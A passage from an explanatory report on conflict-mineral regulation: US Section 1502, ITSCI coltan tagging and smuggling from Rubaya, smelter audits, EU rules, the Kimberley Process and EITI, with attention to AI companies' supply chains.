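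But the earlier date also has a drawback, because the law's estimated effect then includes anything else that made the affected territories more violent than others after July 2010. Hans Christensen, an accounting researcher whom GAO cites, points to American diplomacy and a new regional certification scheme in the same years. M23's first rebellion, in 2012 and 2013, also took place in the affected area. GAO reran its analysis without the years after 2016, when fighting surged again, and the gold result held, but that test still included the years of M23's first rebellion.

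I would choose the date according to the decision at hand.

The studies that start in 2010 are relevant to a legislator considering a similar law for cobalt, since a new law could set off another boycott. The period after 2014 is more relevant to a president deciding whether to end the existing rule, because repeal can't undo a boycott that happened fifteen years ago.

### Miners' families

The law may have increased infant deaths as well as violence. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, found that it raised the probability of infant death by at least 143 per cent in villages near the targeted mines. They also found some evidence that mothers there used less health care for their babies, possibly because families had lost their mining income.

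An effect that large would raise a death rate of 6 per cent, for example, to nearly 15 per cent, so the exact size deserves some caution. Kabila's ban also overlaps with the start of the period, as it does in the studies of violence. Still, even a much smaller effect could outweigh a modest fall in fighting. Such an effect wouldn't show up in any of the studies of violence, because conflict databases don't record infants who die for lack of medicine.

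### The case for keeping the law

Defenders of Section 1502 accept that miners suffered but argue that the law gradually cleaned up the 3T trade. A 2017 US State Department cable reported fewer armed groups and less crime around 3T mines after tracing schemes began, but no such improvement around gold mines. In a 2020 report cited by GAO, households in areas with these schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers. IPIS found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35 per cent of 3T sites, compared with 55 per cent of gold sites.

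This evidence is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the law. Tracing schemes may have started in the safer places, and gold would attract armed groups in any case because it is easy to hide. An expert told GAO that security also improved because companies industrialised some of the sites and brought in guards. Some of the gains have since disappeared. UN experts reported in December 2023 that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and by June 2024 M23 and other armed groups controlled the mineral trade there.

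The law's supporters have a better case when they argue that it changed what companies know and do. Before 2010, few electronics companies could name the smelters that supplied them. Industry representatives told GAO that the rule gives companies a reason to demand information from suppliers and to drop those that refuse. In 2023, 42 companies voluntarily reported on cobalt, which the law doesn't cover. When President Trump considered suspending the law in 2017, Congo's mining minister warned that doing so would encourage armed groups.

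### The case against it

Seventy academics and other experts argued in a 2014 open letter that the law was based on a misunderstanding of the war, since minerals are not its main cause. Armed groups can also replace lost mining income. After 2010, some turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil. In 2022, M23 was collecting about $27,000 a month from people carrying goods on foot through a single border crossing.

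The last figure also shows the limits of this argument. M23 later made at least several hundred thousand dollars a month from Rubaya's coltan, and it would need many border crossings to replace that income. Cutting off mineral money probably wouldn't end the war, but it could make a group like M23 considerably poorer.

Business groups and Republican politicians complain more about cost. In a June letter to the president, the leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) say that companies have spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance. The figures come from a 2015 newspaper article. If they refer to the first round of reports, when 1,321 companies filed, they work out at about $540,000 and 4,500 hours per company. That is trivial for Nvidia or Microsoft, but it would matter to a small manufacturer. It is harder to judge whether the reports are worth even that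 much, since most companies still can't say where their metal came from.

The letter also argues that the rule drives American companies out of central Africa and leaves its minerals to China. This is partly true, since Chinese buyers stayed when others left. But much of the letter's evidence of harm concerns the boycott and the years just after it. It doesn't show that American companies would return if the rule were removed now, when M23 controls Rubaya and the US has sanctioned several of the people and firms in the trade.

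### Is the law still in force?

In February 2017 the *Guardian* published a leaked draft of an order by President Trump to suspend Section 1502 for two years. The order never took effect. The abstract of Stoop and colleagues' paper states that Trump suspended the section, but the main text correctly describes the order as a draft.

Enforcement did weaken that April, when SEC staff said after the final judgment in the free-speech case that they would not recommend action against companies that left due diligence out of their filings. The SEC's chairman said in 2018 that such staff statements don't bind the commission, so in principle it could still act. Some companies have concluded that nobody will punish them for ignoring the rule. Most have kept following it, partly because their customers expect them to. The number of filings rose slightly in 2023 after falling for nine years.

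Congress is now considering a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026), that would repeal Section 1502 outright. Bill Huizenga, who also signed the June letter, introduced it in January 2026. The Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 24 a week later and reported it to the full House on 19 March.

CDX's *U.S. Congress* (2026), a notice from a compliance-data vendor, probably wrongly reports that the bill passed the House and went to the Senate. The notice has the same date as the committee's report, and the list of actions in wtfvote.us' *To amend the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* ends with the bill waiting on the House calendar, with no vote by the full House.

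The president could also act without Congress. To end the requirements permanently, he would have to determine that armed groups no longer benefit from the mineral trade, and that determination would be very hard to defend while M23 taxes coltan at Rubaya. To revise or waive them, he would only have to find that doing so serves national security. The committee's leaders asked him to consider ending the rule and, failing that, to revise or waive it. He does not appear to have done any of these, so the rule seems to remain in force in December 2026.

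Repealing Section 1502 would probably change little at the mines in the short run, because the boycott is long past and Rubaya's ore already reaches the market through Rwanda. But it would make AI companies harder to investigate, because they could stop publishing the smelter lists that Global Witness relied on.

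## OECD guidance, mineral tags and smelter audits

Section 1502 requires companies to follow a recognised framework when they trace their minerals. Most use the 2011 guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. Industry schemes for tagging ore and auditing smelters also follow it, and the European Union has made it compulsory for importers. AI companies depend on this system when they report on their tantalum and tin.

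### The five steps

The guidance covers every company from the mine to the finished product. The OECD's *Responsible Business Conduct* outlines it briefly. A tantalum smelter would do roughly the following.

1. It adopts a policy on conflict minerals, trains its staff, keeps records on its suppliers and gives people a way to complain.
2. It looks for red flags, such as ore from a war zone. If it finds one, it investigates the mine, the route and the traders.
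3. It decides what to do about the risks it has found.
4. It has an independent auditor check its due diligence.
5. It publishes a report every year.

The third step is the hardest, because a buyer that drops a supplier loses its influence over it, and the miners lose a customer. If there is a reasonable risk that a supplier is connected to armed groups or serious abuses, the buyer should stop buying at once. For lesser problems, such as unpaid taxes, it can keep buying while the supplier makes measurable improvements, or suspend purchases for a time, as Altiorem's *Practical guide to minerals due diligence implementation* explains. The electronics companies that abandoned eastern Congo after 2010 mostly skipped this step.

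The guidance isn't binding, and many governments have done little to promote it. When the OECD (2022) surveyed the 47 countries that had signed up, 36 per cent didn't reply or didn't mention the guidance. Industry did more. Associations representing about 95 per cent of tantalum production had set due diligence requirements for their members. But only 31 per cent of the smelters and refiners that the OECD studied in 2018 disclosed any due diligence, up from 9 per cent in 2014.

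### Who runs the checks and who pays

| Check | Where it happens | Who runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITSCI tags | Mine to exporter | A non-profit organisation, with state agents attaching the tags | Mostly mining, trading and smelting companies |
| Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI) audits | Smelter | An industry association | Member companies; smelters usually pay for their own audits |
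| EU regulation | Import into the EU | National authorities | Importers pay for due diligence, governments for enforcement |

Companies between the mine and the smelter typically provide at least 80 per cent of ITSCI's money, and manufacturers provide less than 1 per cent, according to ITSCI's *Our Governance and Finance*. Most of the money comes from a levy on each tonne of metal, which ITSCI usually collects from the international trader. ITSCI's *Full Participation* leaves the division of this cost to commercial contracts, so diggers may bear some of it through lower prices for their ore.

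This arrangement gives ITSCI a financial reason to keep tagging, because it loses income when it suspends a large exporter. But it has suspended several, and it doesn't operate for profit. The tin industry's trade association ran the scheme until May 2026. An independent organisation with its own board now runs it, which may reduce the conflict of interest, though the levy remains.

### One bag of ore, if everything works

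Suppose a team digs 40 kilos of coltan at a registered mine in Rwanda. A government agent weighs the bag, closes it with a numbered tag and writes the details in a logbook. ITSCI has estimated how much ore the mine can plausibly produce, so it should notice if the logbook shows far more.

An exporter in Kigali buys the bag, combines the ore with other tagged ore and sells it to a trading company, which ships it to a smelter in China. The smelter receives the tag records and checks whether the named mines could have produced that much ore. Later, an auditor from RMI's programme checks the smelter's procedures. If the smelter passes, RMI lists it as conformant. A capacitor maker buys the tantalum, and the company that designs the server eventually receives the smelter's name, but no tag number.

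ITSCI (2026) reports that the scheme used 689,903 tags in 2025 and covered 22,433 tonnes of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore. It also counted 788 joint monitoring visits, about one for every four of its mines, so at most mines the record depends on the agent with the tags for most of the year.

### How smuggled ore gets a tag

The smugglers who spoke to Global Witness described several ways around the tagging system. One said that the exporter's staff in Kigali put tags on coltan from Masisi, the Congolese territory that includes Rubaya, and "thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A trader said he received his tags in Kibumba, on the Congolese side of the border. In each case, a genuine tag ends up on a bag of ore from somewhere else, and the bag will pass every later check of its tag number.

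These accounts come from a few anonymous people, but ITSCI's own records suggest similar problems. In 2025 it reported 70 incidents in Rwanda involving implausible production or misuse of tags.

In its defence, ITSCI pointed to these incident reports, its warning letters and its suspensions. It also told Global Witness that it checks whether each mine's production is plausible, which is more informative than looking at national totals. But ITSCI refused to share the mine-level figures, citing confidentiality, so outsiders can't repeat the check.

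ITSCI's suspensions have also had limited effect, because exporters can use another scheme. Better Mining, a competing scheme run by the consultancy SLR, expanded in Rwanda in 2025. In November, ITSCI suspended the exporter Philbert Trading Minerals, and Better Mining began working with the company the same month. Another exporter, Space Mining, had joined Better Mining in March, seven months before ITSCI suspended it. Traders said that both companies bought Rubaya coltan in 2025, and that Space Mining did so while working with Better Mining.

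A suspended company may also be able to keep exporting under another name. Sunrise Metal Company stopped exporting after ITSCI suspended it in April 2025. At the same time, Better Off Equipment & Solutions began exporting to three of Sunrise's former customers. The two companies gave the same address in their corporate documents, and Better Off started working with Better Mining that month.

Better Mining denies tagging conflict coltan. It says it vets companies before they join, controls how it issues tags, monitors sites and uses outside auditors. It also says that Global Witness has not shown that conflict ore entered its system, and that it has given Sunrise no tags and has not decided whether to accept it. Better Mining's reply is hard to check because, unlike ITSCI, it does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds.

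Global Witness has accused ITSCI of using unfair means to keep rival schemes out, which ITSCI denies. Competition between schemes could in principle raise standards, but exporters choose the scheme and help pay for it, so they have reason to prefer the one that scrutinizes them least. Some exporters have started their own schemes.

### The trade-data test

Global Witness also compared Rwanda's exports of ITSCI-tagged coltan with its total coltan exports. The figures below are in tonnes, with ranges where published versions of the same statistics differ.

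| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda's official exports | 2,070 | 2,384 | 2,596–2,743 |
| Exports with ITSCI tags | 2,021–2,058 | 2,339–2,354 | 2,038 |
| Imports from Rwanda that other countries reported | 1,929 | 2,909 | 3,264 |

Official exports rose by 314 tonnes between 2023 and 2024, and tagged exports rose by about the same amount. Global Witness takes this as evidence that ITSCI tagged much of the extra coltan arriving from Rubaya.

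ITSCI was tagging about 98 per cent of Rwanda's coltan, so its total would have risen with the country's whether the extra ore came from Congo or Rwanda. The figures do show that almost no coltan left Rwanda officially without a tag. If smuggled coltan was part of the official exports in 2024, as the traders' testimony indicates, nearly all of it must have been tagged too.

ITSCI (2025) replied that exports from any area commonly rise or fall by 20 to 30 per cent in a year, so a 14 per cent increase in tagged coltan was not unusual. But coltan's share of the ore ITSCI tagged also grew from 21 to 31 per cent between 2020 and 2024, and Global Witness thinks smuggling from Rubaya is the most likely reason.

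In 2025, however, tagged exports fell by 13 per cent while Rwanda's total kept growing, so between a fifth and a quarter of its official coltan exports no longer went through ITSCI. ITSCI concludes that its scheme can't be responsible for the increase. It says tagged exports fell partly because it stopped supplying tags to mining companies that had begun using several schemes at once. The figures suggest that the fastest-growing part of the trade had moved to other schemes, but they don't show that the remaining tagged ore was clean.

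Some coltan may also leave Rwanda without entering its export statistics. In 2024 other countries reported importing 525 tonnes more than Rwanda reported exporting. Slow shipping could explain some of this gap, because in 2023 the imports were smaller than the exports. But over all three years imports exceed exports by roughly 900 to 1,050 tonnes, which is harder to explain by shipping delays. ITSCI warns that trade databases often contain errors, and one country has already corrected a large figure for 2025.

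### The fingerprint test

The German fingerprint test can check a bag's origin without relying on its tag. Coltan from different deposits contains different traces of other elements, so scientists can analyse grains from the bag and compare them with reference samples from the mine named in the paperwork. The test cost millions of dollars to develop.

The method needs good reference samples, and it is likely to work less well on bags that contain ore from several mines, or where two deposits are geologically similar. Global Witness reports that experts still broadly accept it as precise. Nobody has used the official version for its intended purpose, because Rwanda still refuses to apply it. Rwanda may have motives other than doubts about reliability. It collects export tax on the coltan, which gives it a reason not to find out where the ore came from, and it has opposed a regional inquiry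 into smuggling.

Private companies use similar tests. Two firms that trade Congolese minerals denied buying from Rubaya and told Global Witness that "geo-fingerprinting" supported their denials. Such results would be more persuasive if an independent laboratory chose the samples and published its findings.

### Did the schemes help miners?

Tagging schemes can do some good at the mines they cover even if they fail to keep out smuggled ore. The best test of this is PRG, IPIS, SFR and Ulula's *Evaluating Due Diligence Programs for Conflict Minerals* (2020), which compared tin, tantalum and tungsten mines with these schemes to similar mines without them. IPIS collected the data at mines and in nearby households in South Kivu and Maniema.

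Near covered mines, 27 per cent fewer households reported a military presence than near uncovered ones, according to UCLA Luskin's *UCLA researchers evaluate efforts to curb trade of conflict minerals*. Researchers heard of child labour at about a third of mines, whether or not a scheme covered them. Supply Chain Connect's *Exploring the Effectiveness of Due Diligence for Policing Conflict Minerals* notes that households near covered mines also reported 58 per cent more tax collection and services from government regulators, but didn't feel any safer.

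Matching makes the comparison fairer, but it only accounts for differences that the researchers measured. The schemes may still have started in places that soldiers were already leaving. The same doubt applies to IPIS's wider surveys, which found less interference at 3T mines than at gold mines.

ITSCI reports a much larger effect. It says a preliminary study by a University of California researcher found that violence fell by 60 per cent between 2012 and 2022 in the Congolese areas ITSCI monitored. ITSCI expected the full study to appear in 2026. This figure deserves caution until the method is public, partly because ITSCI suspends work where armed groups take over. If the data exclude those places, the remaining ones will look more peaceful. GAO's analysis of whole territories found no such fall in 3T areas.

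Certification may also help at gold mines. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Nothing Gold Can Stay* found that battles became about 7.5 per cent less likely within 10 kilometres of a gold mine in the six years after it was certified, though this estimate may be slightly too high. Artisanal gold has no large tagging scheme, so official attention to a mine may discourage armed groups even without tags.

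There is little sign that miners earn more. The matched study found hints of greater prosperity near covered mines, but these could easily be due to chance. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, critics say that ITSCI hasn't improved miners' lives, and ITSCI answers that its mandate is limited. A more plausible economic benefit is that ITSCI gave foreign buyers a way to return after the boycott. At the Kalimbi tin mine in South Kivu, tagged exports resumed in 2012 after a two-year embargo. Without the scheme, many of the 88,000 miners it now covers might have had to sell to smugglers at a discount.

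Funding aimed at a specific problem may achieve more than tagging alone. In 2015 and 2016, Boeing and Microsoft paid for a project against child labour around Manono, in south-eastern Congo. ITSCI says that 23 mines banned child labour and that the number of children working in the area fell by 89 per cent within a year. This count is the scheme's own and doesn't show whether the children stayed away after the project ended.

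### The EU's rules

The EU's Conflict Minerals Regulation has applied since January 2021. It covers the same four metals as the American law, but from conflict zones anywhere in the world. It also goes further than disclosure by making the OECD's voluntary guidance mandatory for importers, as IPIS's *The EU conflict minerals regulation* (2023) explains.

The EU regulation applies to relatively few companies. The European Commission's *Review of the functioning and effectiveness of Regulation (EU) 2017/821* (2024) counted 8,286 importers in 2022, of which 477 imported enough metal or ore to fall under the rules. The EU set the thresholds so that these larger importers would account for at least 95 per cent of the volume. Finished products are exempt, so the regulation does not require a company importing servers from Taiwan to ask where the tantalum in their capacitors came from.

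National authorities enforce the regulation, and their efforts vary widely. By mid-2023, 12 of the 27 member states had planned or begun checks on importers. Some of the others had no importers above the thresholds, and Poland had not yet passed the necessary law. Most importers relied on industry schemes, and in most checks on these importers, they couldn't name their minerals' country of origin, although the regulation requires them to.

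The Commission also found no effect in producing countries that it could attribute to the regulation. In Congo, people in the trade knew about the OECD's steps and the American law, but few had heard of the EU regulation. This is unsurprising, since the EU bought only 7 per cent of Congo's tantalum exports in 2022 and almost none of its tin. IPIS's *EU acknowledges shortcomings of conflict minerals regulation* also blames poor transparency, uneven enforcement and too little contact with people in mining countries.

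Consultants maintain a list of high-risk areas to help importers. At the time of the review, it included all of Congo but no part of Rwanda. The list is only a guide, and importers are supposed to look further, but coltan smuggled from Rubaya and given Rwandan papers would appear to come from a safer place.

In 2025 the EU formally recognised RMI's smelter audits. Importers can now cite them as evidence that they meet their obligations, although they remain legally responsible for their own purchases. At the time, smelters that handled Rwandan coltan were passing these audits.

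A broader EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, will require large companies to look for human-rights and environmental harm throughout their supply chains, whatever the material. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to delay compliance until July 2029. Global Witness wants thresholds of 1,000 employees and €450 million. Both sets of thresholds would cover Amazon and Microsoft but exclude a metals trader with billions in sales and only a few hundred employees.

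### China's guidelines

China's rules could matter more than Europe's, because most of the smelters that process Rwanda's coltan are Chinese. In 2015 a Chinese chamber of commerce for metal traders published voluntary due diligence guidelines that closely follow the OECD's five steps. The Chinese smelters that replied to Global Witness said they already follow the OECD's guidance, so a second voluntary code with the same steps probably changes little.

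### What an AI company can learn from a smelter audit

An AI company that relies on RMI's audits can learn the names of smelters in its supply chain and whether an auditor approved their procedures, but not whether those smelters bought smuggled ore. This is mainly because nobody adds up the purchases from each mine.

Suppose a Rwandan mine can produce 10 tonnes of coltan a year, and four smelters each buy 8 tonnes that supposedly came from it. Each smelter's auditor sees a plausible amount, but the mine has apparently sold 32 tonnes. Smelters and auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine or how much, so none of them would notice the excess.

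Audit reports can also be unreliable about the country of origin. Two Chinese smelters' reports indicated that neither bought from high-risk areas, but Global Witness found that both had bought Rwandan coltan during the period under review. RMI said that the delay between mine and smelter might explain this too, and that it has tried to make the limits of its audits clear to members.

An AI company could estimate its exposure to coltan smuggled from Rubaya. At the rate UN experts estimated, the coltan smuggled from there between May and December 2024 would equal 40 per cent of Rwanda's official coltan exports that year. A smelter that got a quarter of its ore from Rwanda would then have got about a tenth of its ore from Rubaya, assuming its purchases were typical. The true share could be much lower, because ITSCI disputes the UN figure and some of the smuggled ore may have bypassed official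 exports. To make the estimate, the company would need each smelter's purchases by country, which it could demand as a condition of doing business.

Large buyers could also press for better checks. They could ask smelters to report their purchases from each mine, in confidence, to an independent body, which could compare the total for each mine with what that mine can produce. They could also pay more towards checks at the mines, since manufacturers now contribute almost nothing to them.

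Global Witness wants companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they have checked the ore's origin and grade before export. ITSCI warns against a broad embargo, which would hurt Rwanda's legitimate miners as well as the smugglers. Both can cite the OECD's guidance, which recommends that companies stop buying from an individual supplier that may be funding an armed group. They disagree about whether the evidence now implicates particular exporters or Rwanda's whole coltan trade. Checking ore before export would spare some honest miners, but Rwanda currently refuses the most precise test.

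## Diamond certification and the publication of mining revenues

Checks on tin and tantalum depend mostly on companies and voluntary schemes, so nobody can make Rwanda test its coltan. Rough diamonds have an older system, the Kimberley Process, in which governments certify exports and turn away imports that lack a certificate. Some of its supporters want to copy it for minerals from eastern Congo. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) deals with a different harm, the theft of public revenue. Governments that join it publish what they receive from mining and oil companies, and the companies publish what they pay.

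### How governments certify diamonds

In the late 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars partly with diamonds. The UN tried to stop this by requiring certificates for diamonds from those two countries, but the rebels smuggled stones through neighbours that issued no certificates. Governments, diamond companies and campaigners began talks in the South African town of Kimberley in 2000, and their certification scheme officially started in January 2003.

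The Kimberley Process's founding document sets out what happens to a shipment.

1. The exporting country controls its own mines and traders well enough to keep rebels' stones out.
2. Its officials seal the diamonds in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate that gives their weight and value and names the exporter and importer.
3. The importing country checks the certificate and confirms to the exporting country what arrived.
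4. Both countries share their production and trade figures with the other participants, who can look for a country that exports more than it could have mined.

Participants in the Kimberley Process may not trade rough diamonds with anyone outside the scheme. The scheme has 60 participants, which represent 86 countries and more than 99 per cent of the trade, according to its *Information for Business*. A country that stays out therefore loses almost all its legal buyers. In 2004 the scheme expelled the Republic of Congo, the smaller neighbour of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the country couldn't explain where its exported diamonds came from. The scheme readmitted it in 2007.

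A certificate is only as reliable as the officials who issue it. It doesn't have to name a country of origin if the parcel contains stones from more than one country, so a trader can mix stones in a hub such as Dubai and export them without stating where they came from. The scheme's participants make decisions by consensus, and inspectors need a country's permission to visit.

### Did certification reduce fighting?

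Binzel, Fehr and Link (2024), in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?*, divided Africa into 10,128 squares about 55 kilometres across and followed them from 1997 to 2013. They compared the 689 squares where people could plausibly dig diamonds from river gravel with all the others. Because records of this kind of mining are poor and fighting can drive miners away, they used geology to identify the 689 squares, finding rivers that pass close to rock likely to contain diamonds and tracing them up to 600 kilometres downstream.

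Between 1997 and 2000, 8.6 per cent of diamond squares had at least one battle in an average year, compared with 3.6 per cent of other squares. Between 2002 and 2005, the figures were 3.8 and 3.1 per cent. The share fell by 4.8 percentage points among diamond squares and 0.5 points among other squares, a difference of 4.3 points.

The study's main estimate is larger, at 5.5 points, because it measures the change from 2001 alone, when diamond areas were somewhat more violent than in the years before. The starting point matters more in the study's stricter tests. The last two columns below show the change from the 1997–2000 average, calculated by subtracting the study's estimate for those years.

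| Squares compared | 2002–05, change from 2001 | 2002–05, change from 1997–2000 | 2010–13, change from 1997–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Africa | −5.5 points | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | −2.8 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Only squares in the same country and year, with controls for climate and terrain | −4.5 | −2.7 | −1.1 |

Angola and Sierra Leone affect the result so much because both had many diamond diggers and wars that ended in early 2002. Angola's war ended after the army killed the rebel leader, Jonas Savimbi, and Sierra Leone's after British and UN troops intervened. Countries were only beginning to issue certificates that year, so the scheme can't have done much to end either war. Without these two countries, the fall from the 1997–2000 average in the first four years is only about 1 point, which may well be chance.

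Comparing squares within the same country removes the effect of a peace that reduces violence equally across the country. But peace reduces violence most where armies had been fighting, and in Angola that included the diamond fields. The wars in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo also formally ended in 2003, and the second row still includes both countries.

Binzel and colleagues ran the same test on 4,405 squares suitable for artisanal gold mining and found no change, so it is unlikely that artisanal mining areas were becoming more peaceful everywhere. The result also gives no sign that fighters moved from diamonds to gold, as some in eastern Congo moved from tin and tantalum to gold after 2010. However, an average for the whole continent could hide such a shift in one country.

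Certification probably reduced fighting, but by less than the main estimate of 5.5 percentage points. A reduction of one to three points, from a starting level of 8.6 percent, seems more plausible. That would still be a considerable achievement for a scheme that began with no staff or budget.

### What counts as a conflict diamond

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance conflict aimed at undermining legitimate governments. Diamonds do not meet this definition just because a government's own soldiers killed people mining them.

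In late 2008, Zimbabwe's army drove artisanal miners out of the Marange diamond fields, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people. The Kimberley Process, the international diamond certification scheme, restricted exports from Marange for a time. An Oxford thesis by Simpson describes this case as the scheme's entry into human rights. But the scheme let exports resume in 2011, and Global Witness left it in protest. Zimbabwe chaired the scheme in 2023. According to IPIS, the Zimbabwean campaigner Farai Maguwu has described repeated accounts of extreme violence against poor villagers who dig for diamonds in Zimbabwe and Angola.

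The definition did cover the Central African Republic. Rebels overthrew its government in 2013 and were making money from diamonds, so the Kimberley Process banned the country's diamond exports. From 2016 it allowed exports again from areas that met its conditions, eventually eight districts in the south-west.

The ban did little to stop rebels from earning money, according to IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic*. Smugglers kept buying diamonds but paid miners less because of the stones' reputation. Many miners switched to gold, which was not banned and became a growing source of money for armed groups. IPIS's *Diamonds, conflict and crime in the Central African Republic*, which draws on interviews with miners, traders and officials, adds that falling diamond prices pushed miners towards gold too. It concludes that the ban often hurt miners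 more than armed groups. The government now plans a gold certificate inspired by the Kimberley Process, according to Africa Intelligence's *The government’s plan to regain control of country's gold* (2026).

In November 2024 the Kimberley Process lifted the rest of its ban on diamonds from the Central African Republic, although armed groups still controlled the country's north-east. After that, no diamonds anywhere were officially labelled "conflict" diamonds, according to JCK's *Kimberley Process Lifts Embargo on Central African Republic*.

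The Kimberley Process's best-known statistic is hard to interpret. Bin Sulayem writes in *Indispensable integrity* that conflict diamonds fell from between 4 and 15 per cent of the market to less than 1 per cent. He chaired the Kimberley Process in 2024 and runs Dubai's commodities trading zone, so he has an interest in the scheme's reputation. The fall is probably real, since the big diamond-funded wars ended. But the share is low today partly because participants have agreed to leave some diamonds out of the count.

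Kimberley Process members have tried several times to change the definition of a conflict diamond. At the 2025 meeting, Western countries wanted it to include state forces, but many African producers objected that this would politicise the scheme and weaken their sovereignty, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. The next meeting, in New Delhi, also ended without agreement on 4 December 2026, as the diamond industry's representative confirmed in IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*.

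### Publishing what companies pay

The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), which began in 2002, is meant to reveal when officials steal a mine's taxes, which a diamond certificate can't show. In each member country, a committee of officials, companies and campaigners oversees a regular report that compares what companies say they paid with what the government says it received.

Suppose a copper company reports paying $50 million in taxes and the treasury reports receiving $42 million. The EITI report would show an $8 million gap, which someone would have to explain. But if the company sold its copper cheaply to a sister firm abroad and so owed $30 million instead of $50 million, both sides would report $30 million and the report would show no gap. Publishing contracts also helps for this reason, and EITI members have had to publish new ones since 2021.

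Oil, gas and mining provide up to 90 per cent of exports and public spending in many poorer countries, according to *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sectors* (Rathinam, Finetti and colleagues, 2019).

The most encouraging result on corruption comes from Zambia, a major copper producer. Fenton Villar and Papyrakis's *Evaluating the impact of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* compares Zambia with a "synthetic" Zambia, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match its record before it joined the EITI. Corruption fell significantly in Zambia relative to this mix, mostly in the early stages. The same method gave less favourable results in Colombia, Guatemala, Honduras, Peru and Trinidad and Tobago. In most comparisons there, perceived corruption didn't change reliably or rose slightly, and the few improvements were small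 and temporary.

The evidence on investment also conflicts. In *Enhancing Foreign Direct Investment via Transparency?* (2013), Maya Schmaljohann estimated that joining the EITI raised foreign investment by about 2 per cent of GDP. In *Energy Governance, Transnational Rules, and the Resource Curse* (2016), Sovacool, Walter and colleagues found that the first 16 countries to meet the EITI's standard did no better on most measures, including investment and corruption, than they had before or than other countries did.

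Revenue is even harder to assess because it changes with metal prices. If the price of copper rises 30 per cent after a country joins, the country's royalties will rise even if officials steal the same share as before.

Countries choose whether to join, which complicates all these studies. A new president who wants to fight corruption might sign up to the EITI, sack dishonest customs officers and raise auditors' pay in the same year. Corruption could then fall even if nobody reads the EITI's reports. Another government might join to please donors and change nothing, which would make the scheme look useless even if it works where politicians take it seriously.

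In *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)*, Fenton Villar deals with part of this problem by giving more weight to non-members that resembled the members at the start, and comparing how the two groups changed. Like the matched study of tagged mines, this method can't adjust for unmeasured factors, such as a president's determination.

Publishing payments may also matter less than punishing bribery. The United States enforced its law against foreign bribery more strictly after 2004, and economic development then increased in African communities near large mines and oil fields, according to research by Christensen, Maffett and Rauter that Binzel and colleagues cite. A company that risks prosecution has a stronger reason to change than one that only has to publish its payments.

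### The Sicomines deal in Congo

Sicomines, a copper and cobalt venture set up in 2008, is the clearest Congolese example of disclosure helping to change a deal. Chinese companies took a 68 per cent stake and promised $3 billion of roads, hospitals and other infrastructure, to be repaid from the mine's profits.

In 2021 a draft report for Congo's EITI committee called the deal "unconscionable". It also revealed a 2017 amendment that sped up payments to the Chinese investors and slowed repayment for the infrastructure. In 2023 the state's financial inspectors reported that Congo had received only $822 million of infrastructure. In March 2024 the two sides agreed to raise the total to $7 billion and to give Congo a royalty of 1.2 per cent of sales. The Chinese companies kept their 68 per cent stake, and the yearly payments depend on the copper price.

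The EITI report was only one of the reasons Congo got a better deal. President Félix Tshisekedi had already said he wanted better terms from mining companies, and the inspectors demanded far more than Congo got. But the report gave his government evidence to use in negotiations and made a secret amendment public. It came 13 years after the original agreement, so disclosure was slow to help even in this favourable case.

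### Would the diamond model work for coltan?

Bin Sulayem's *From Avoidance to Accountability* proposes binding certification between states for minerals from Congo and its neighbours. IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer* argues that the diamond scheme conceals problems more than it solves them. The diamond trade differs from the trade in these minerals in ways that support both arguments.

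| | Rough diamonds | Tin, tantalum and tungsten |
|---|---|---|
| Goods without a certificate or tag | Participating governments must refuse them | Many buyers can still import them legally |
| Who takes part | Governments covering over 99% of trade | Companies that join, or that US or EU rules cover |
| Where processing is concentrated | India cuts and polishes over 90% of diamonds | Eight smelters, six of them Chinese, handle most Rwandan coltan |
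| Weight of $1 million of goods | About 1.3 kg | About 15 tonnes of coltan |

The diamond weight is based on the Central African Republic's average price between 2004 and 2013, and the coltan weight is based on ore prices at the end of 2025. India's share comes from IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026).

The main advantage of certifying coltan as diamonds are certified is the import ban, which could also apply to the Chinese buyers whom Section 1502 doesn't reach. If China's customs officers refused coltan without a certificate, smugglers would lose most of their current buyers. Border guards who wanted to stop smuggling would also find coltan much easier to intercept than diamonds, because a million dollars' worth of coltan needs a truck, while the same value of diamonds fits in a small bag.

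But Rwandan officials don't seem to want to stop the smuggling. Under the diamond model, they would certify their own country's exports, so smuggled ore could get a genuine certificate as easily as it now gets a genuine tag. Congo and Rwanda already issue certificates under a regional scheme, and these haven't stopped the smuggling.

M23 is a rebel movement, so its coltan would fit even the narrow definition used for conflict diamonds. Getting a decision against Rwanda would be harder. The expulsion of the Republic of Congo is a useful precedent, because that country was also exporting minerals it couldn't account for. But under a consensus rule, Rwanda or any ally could block Rwanda's suspension. A coltan scheme would need the power to suspend members without their consent, and independent tests of the ore before export. It would also need to give honest miners a legal way to sell, or they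 might switch to gold, as miners did in the Central African Republic.

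## Cobalt mining in southern Congo

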